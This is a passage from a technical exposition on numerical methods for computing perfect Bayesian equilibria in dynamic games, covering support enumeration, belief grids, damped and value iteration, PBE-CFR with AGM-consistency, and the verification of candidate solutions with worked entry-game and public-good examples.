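In both solutions, high-cost players would lose by contributing. If both low-cost players randomise, solving two equations gives the symmetric equilibrium, with a probability of 0.741. In the other four cases, only one low-cost player randomises, and no probability makes that player indifferent. The nine cases therefore contain three solutions.

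With two actions, the number of cases is 3 to the power of the total number of types. If each player has two types, five players give 59,049 cases and ten give about 3.5 billion. More actions also add cases, because a type's support can be any non-empty set of actions. Two players with two types and five actions each give 31⁴ = 923,521 cases.

A jump in payoffs is harmless when it leaves the sign of a type's gain from an action unchanged. If the gain jumps from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, the type's best response stays the same. Vasal and colleagues prove, for two players with two types and two actions each, that the stage equation has a solution if, wherever a gain jumps, it is either zero at that point or has the same sign everywhere nearby. The first period of the public-good game does not meet this condition but still has solutions, so checking the cases can find solutions even where the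 theorem does not apply.

### A grid of beliefs

A program that solves the stage equation on a grid of beliefs usually estimates the continuation value between grid points by linear interpolation. This works well where the value changes smoothly but can cause large errors near a jump.

In the entry game, the second market is worth 0 to a weak incumbent at beliefs below 0.5 and 2 at beliefs above. Suppose the grid contains only the beliefs 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the second entrant enters at 0.5, where it is indifferent. The stored values are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak incumbent is indifferent when the second market is worth 1, and linear interpolation between 0.5 and 0.75 gives that value at a belief of 0.625. For Bayes' rule to produce this belief, weak incumbents must fight with probability 0.15 instead of the correct 0.25. If the second entrant stays out when indifferent, the computed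 probability is 0.42. With a grid spacing of 0.01, the two probabilities are 0.245 and 0.255.

The original stage equation had no solution for the first market, whichever way the tie was broken. Replacing the jump with a sloping straight line makes the change continuous, which gives the equation a solution. But the slope also implies behaviour that is not in the table. A value of 1 means that the second entrant stays out half the time, whereas in the table it always enters or always stays out.

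On a fine grid, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of players. With 101 points for each player's belief, a game between two players with two types each has 10,201 grid points per period and about 826,000 cases to check. With four players, there are about 104 million grid points.

Some games allow a finite set of beliefs without a grid. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken (2023), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification*, study auctions with several rounds, where a bidder's private value can be any number in a range. They divide this range into intervals and make all bidders with values in the same interval bid the same amount. Bidders don't randomise, so the announcement after a round can only rule out some of the intervals. With ten intervals, there are at most 1,023 possible beliefs about each bidder, one for each non-empty set of intervals.

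### Iteration

Repeated best responses settle quickly in Kyle's one-auction model but cycle forever in the entry game.

*Damped* iteration moves only part of the way towards the best response. If we move a tenth of the way each time in the entry game, starting from a weak incumbent that never fights, the probability of fighting goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. The last value is above 0.25, so the best response is now to accommodate, and the probability falls to 0.244. From then on, it stays between 0.225 and 0.325. Smaller steps narrow this range, and steps that shrink at a suitable rate make the probability converge to 0.25. We still have to find the second entrant's response separately, by calculating how often it must stay out to make a weak incumbent indifferent.

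Damping does not help when the best-response graph rises, as it does in the example of workers who can take a test. In that example, damped iteration still moves away from the solution at 0.75, towards 0 or 1. Support enumeration would find all three solutions.

For each round of an auction, Thoma and colleagues work out what the later rounds are worth and then compute best responses repeatedly within that round. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* instead iterates over all periods at once. It studies zero-sum games in which two players influence a state that each observes with noise, and neither sees the other's actions. To estimate the state, player 1 must account for player 2's probable actions, which depend on player 2's strategy.

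The algorithm starts with a guess for both strategies. A forward pass computes how each player should estimate the state if those strategies are correct, and how accurate the estimates will be. A backward pass then finds new strategies that are optimal given these estimates, and the two passes repeat. Each iteration needs only a few matrices per period, instead of a table covering every possible belief.

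This simplicity depends on strong assumptions. Each player's action must be a linear function of their own estimate. Each player also assumes the other's estimate matches their own, which avoids an endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs. The result is therefore an approximate equilibrium.

### Games without a last period

If a game goes on forever, the backward pass has no last period to start from. Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2016), in *Structured Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in Infinite Horizon Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, look for a strategy and a value function that stay the same in every period. Let δ, a number below 1, be the *discount factor*, the weight that players give to next period's payoff relative to the same payoff now. If only one player moves and types never change, the two conditions are

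- γ̃(·|x) maximises the sum, over all actions a, of γ(a|x) × [r(x, a) + δV(F(π, γ̃, a), x)]
- V(π, x) equals this sum when γ = γ̃.

These conditions must hold for every type and belief. Here V and γ̃ are both unknown and depend on each other, whereas in the backward pass we already know V for the next period when we solve for γ̃.

A single decision-maker can solve a similar problem by *value iteration*, which starts with any guess for V, finds the best action at every belief, uses the resulting payoffs as the next guess, and repeats. If every continuation value changes by at most d, a maximiser's best payoff changes by at most δd. With δ = 0.95, two guesses that start 1 apart are therefore less than 0.006 apart after 100 rounds. A procedure that always brings two guesses closer in this way is a *contraction*, and it leads to the same solution from any starting point.

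Vasal and colleagues point out that this argument fails here because the strategy condition is not a maximisation. A small change in payoffs can remove one solution of the stage equation and leave only a very different one.

In the test example, if an able worker who takes the test gets 1.79 after paying for it, there is a solution in which nobody takes the test and everyone earns 1.80. If the payoff from the test rises to 1.81, every able worker takes it, and workers without it earn 1. Raising one payoff by 0.02 therefore lowers the payoff of less able workers by 0.80. If the payoff from the test came from the current guess for V, value iteration could keep jumping between the two outcomes.

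Sinha and Anastasopoulos prove that any bounded solution of the joint equations gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They cut the game off after T periods and pay each player V at that point. The backward pass then gives the same strategy and the same V in every period, so no deviation is profitable in the shortened game. Play after the cut-off makes little difference if T is large. In the public-good game, payoffs in a single period differ by at most 1.2, so with δ = 0.95, play after period 200 changes the total payoff by less than 0.001.

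The theorem does not say when a solution exists, and Sinha and Anastasopoulos leave that question open. In the public-good game, they found solutions numerically on a grid of beliefs. The next table multiplies the total values at δ = 0.95 by 0.05, which turns them into averages per round:

| Player's cost | Value per round across all beliefs | Two players of this type who take turns | Two players of this type who contribute independently |
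|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.865 to 0.894 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.395 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The last two columns are benchmarks, not equilibria. Two players with cost c who take turns contributing each get 1 in half the rounds and 1 − c in the other half, or 1 − c/2 on average. If each contributes independently with the same probability p, the average payoff is p(2 − c − p), which is at most (1 − c/2)².

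The equilibrium values are close to those from perfect turn-taking. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks assume that both players have the same cost, while the equilibrium values are averages over low-cost and high-cost opponents. Sinha and Anastasopoulos also give no bound on the error from the grid.

The discount factor δ changes how players use their reputations. At δ = 0, high-cost players never contribute. At 0.5 and 0.95, they sometimes do if others think their cost is low and the opponent's is high. Low-cost players with a reputation for high costs become less willing to contribute as δ rises, because they hope the opponent will contribute instead.

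### PBE-CFR

These methods summarise the past by a public belief. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) work with the full game tree instead, so they can also look for equilibria that are not belief-based. Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, adapts counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which ReBeL used in its search, to finite two-player games.

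An *information set* is a group of histories that the player to move cannot tell apart. In the entry game, the second entrant has one that contains two histories, a fight by a strong incumbent and a fight by a weak one. PBE-CFR goes through the following steps:

1. Make all actions equally likely at every information set, and all histories within a set equally likely.
2. At each information set, calculate the expected payoff of each action under the current beliefs and strategies. An action's *regret* is this payoff minus the payoff of the current mixed strategy. Add it to the action's running total.
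3. Give each action with a positive total a probability proportional to that total, and give the others probability zero. Totals of 3, 1 and −2, for example, lead to probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 percent.
4. Recompute the beliefs from the new strategies, then return to step 2.
5. After T iterations, average the strategies from all iterations with equal weights, and compute the beliefs once more.

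Ordinary CFR multiplies regrets by the probability that chance and the other players' choices lead to the information set. In a single market with a weak incumbent, this probability is zero if the entrant never enters. The incumbent then accumulates no regret about its plan to fight, so the empty threat can remain in the solution. PBE-CFR does not multiply regrets by this probability. If the incumbent currently fights half the time, it expects −0.5 after entry and would get 0 from accommodating. The regret for accommodating is therefore 0.5, however unlikely entry is.

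### Beliefs from a plausibility order

Step 4 uses Bayes' rule at information sets that the current strategies can reach. Elsewhere, it uses *AGM-consistency*, a condition that Giacomo Bonanno introduced in 2011. He named it after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed a theory of belief revision.

The condition requires a *plausibility order*, a ranking of all histories. Extending a history by an action leaves it equally plausible if the strategy gives that action positive probability, and makes it less plausible otherwise. Within each information set, the player must give positive probability to all of the most plausible histories and no others.

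Suppose everyone knows that the incumbent is weak, that the first entrant is supposed to stay out, and that the incumbent would accommodate if the first entrant came in. If the second entrant learns only that the first one entered, it must conclude that the incumbent accommodated. A fight would be less plausible because it would require a second unexpected action.

The condition does not settle what one player's unexpected action reveals about another player's type. Suppose again that the incumbent may be strong, and that a weak incumbent would always fight. After an unexpected entry and a fight, the order may rank either type as more plausible. If it ranks them equally, PBE-CFR gives each probability 0.5. AGM-consistency allows this, but Fudenberg and Tirole's stricter definition of PBE requires the belief to stay at 0.2. The second entrant enters if the belief is 0.2 but is indifferent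 if it is 0.5. An equilibrium that PBE-CFR finds may therefore fail the stricter definition.

### What is known about its accuracy

Konicki and colleagues' main theorem is that PBE-CFR converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in Bonanno's sense, in two-player zero-sum games. After T iterations, the regret at an information set is at most the range of the player's payoffs times the number of actions, divided by √T. With a payoff range of 2 and three actions, 360,000 iterations guarantee a regret of at most 0.01.

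However, the proof contains a gap. It relies on the regret of the average strategy being "by definition" no greater than the average regret over the iterations. But Bayes' rule is not linear, so the belief computed from an average strategy can differ from the average of the beliefs.

Suppose weak incumbents in the entry game never fight in one iteration and always fight in the next. After a fight, the second entrant's belief is 1 in the first iteration and 0.2 in the second, an average of 0.6, so staying out produces no regret on average. But under the average strategy, weak incumbents fight half the time, which gives a belief of 1/3 and makes entering worth 0.17 more than staying out. The entry game is not zero-sum, but the same calculation applies in zero-sum games. Ordinary CFR avoids the problem because it gives more weight to the iteration in which fights are common. The theorem may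 still be true, but it needs another argument.

For games that are not zero-sum, the evidence is experimental. Konicki and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 2,000 games derived from PrivateGenGoof, an abstract relative of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, chance draws an outcome that neither player sees. Player 1 then acts, and player 2 responds after seeing that action. Each player gets a random reward between 0 and 10 per round. The smaller version has three rounds and four actions per player, and the larger has four rounds and five actions. A program built the test games as simplified models of these two versions, adding strategies step by step.

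For each test game, they measured the most that a player could gain by changing the choice at one information set. The table shows the averages over all games:

| Iterations | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These gains are small compared with total payoffs of around 10, but ten times as many iterations reduced them by only 30 percent in the smaller version and 15 percent in the larger. If they had shrunk in proportion to 1/√T, they would have fallen by 68 percent, so the results do not show that the error eventually disappears. PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

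Konicki and colleagues also used PBE-CFR to decide which strategies to add when building a simplified model of a large game. In a version of Goofspiel with hidden actions, PBE-CFR mostly led to better models than ordinary CFR. In a bargaining game, neither method was clearly better, perhaps because players often had little left to infer from each other's moves.

### Checking a proposed solution

Whichever method produces a candidate, checking it is easier than finding it, because both the strategy and the conjecture are now given:

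1. Start from the prior and use the proposed strategy to recompute the belief after every history, including unexpected ones. Compare these beliefs with the proposed ones.
2. Work backward to find what each type would earn from any point on by following the strategy.
3. Keep the beliefs and all other choices fixed. For each type at each history, try every available action and record the largest gain.

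If the beliefs match and no gain is positive, the candidate is an equilibrium by the one-shot-deviation principle. Konicki and colleagues provide a similar procedure for game trees and a routine that tests for AGM-consistency.

Numerical solutions usually leave players small gains from deviating. If changing a single choice never gains a player more than ε, then changing several choices over T periods gains at most Tε. In an infinite game with discount factor δ, the bound is ε/(1 − δ), so gains of at most 0.001 per choice could total as much as 0.02 when δ = 0.95.

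Step 3 holds the beliefs and the other players' strategies fixed, as does the definition of sequential rationality in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025). A test that updated the belief for each deviation would check the commitment version instead and would reject the correct solution of the entry game.

The check also reveals the problem with the grid solution. With a spacing of 0.01, weak incumbents fight with probability 0.245, which is close to 0.25. But the recomputed belief after a fight is 0.505, and at that belief the second entrant stays out according to the table. Fighting is then worth 1, so a weak incumbent gains 0.755 by always fighting. A finer grid would barely reduce this gain. If the second entrant instead stays out half the time at 0.505, as the sloping line implies, a weak incumbent gains nothing by deviating,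 and the second entrant could gain only 0.0025 by always staying out.

In Thoma and colleagues' auctions, the check has to cover infinitely many private values. Bidders whose values fall in the same interval bid the same, so within that interval the payoff from the proposed strategy is a straight line when plotted against the bidder's value. The best payoff a bidder could get is the highest of many such lines, so its graph is convex. The gap between the two is therefore largest at one end of the interval. If the possible gain is 0.01 at one end and 0.02 at the other, no bidder in between can gain more than 0.02. Thoma and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to bound the possible gain in the original auction as well as in the simplified one that the program solved. They need the bound because the auction may have no exact equilibrium, and the iteration may not converge even if one exists.
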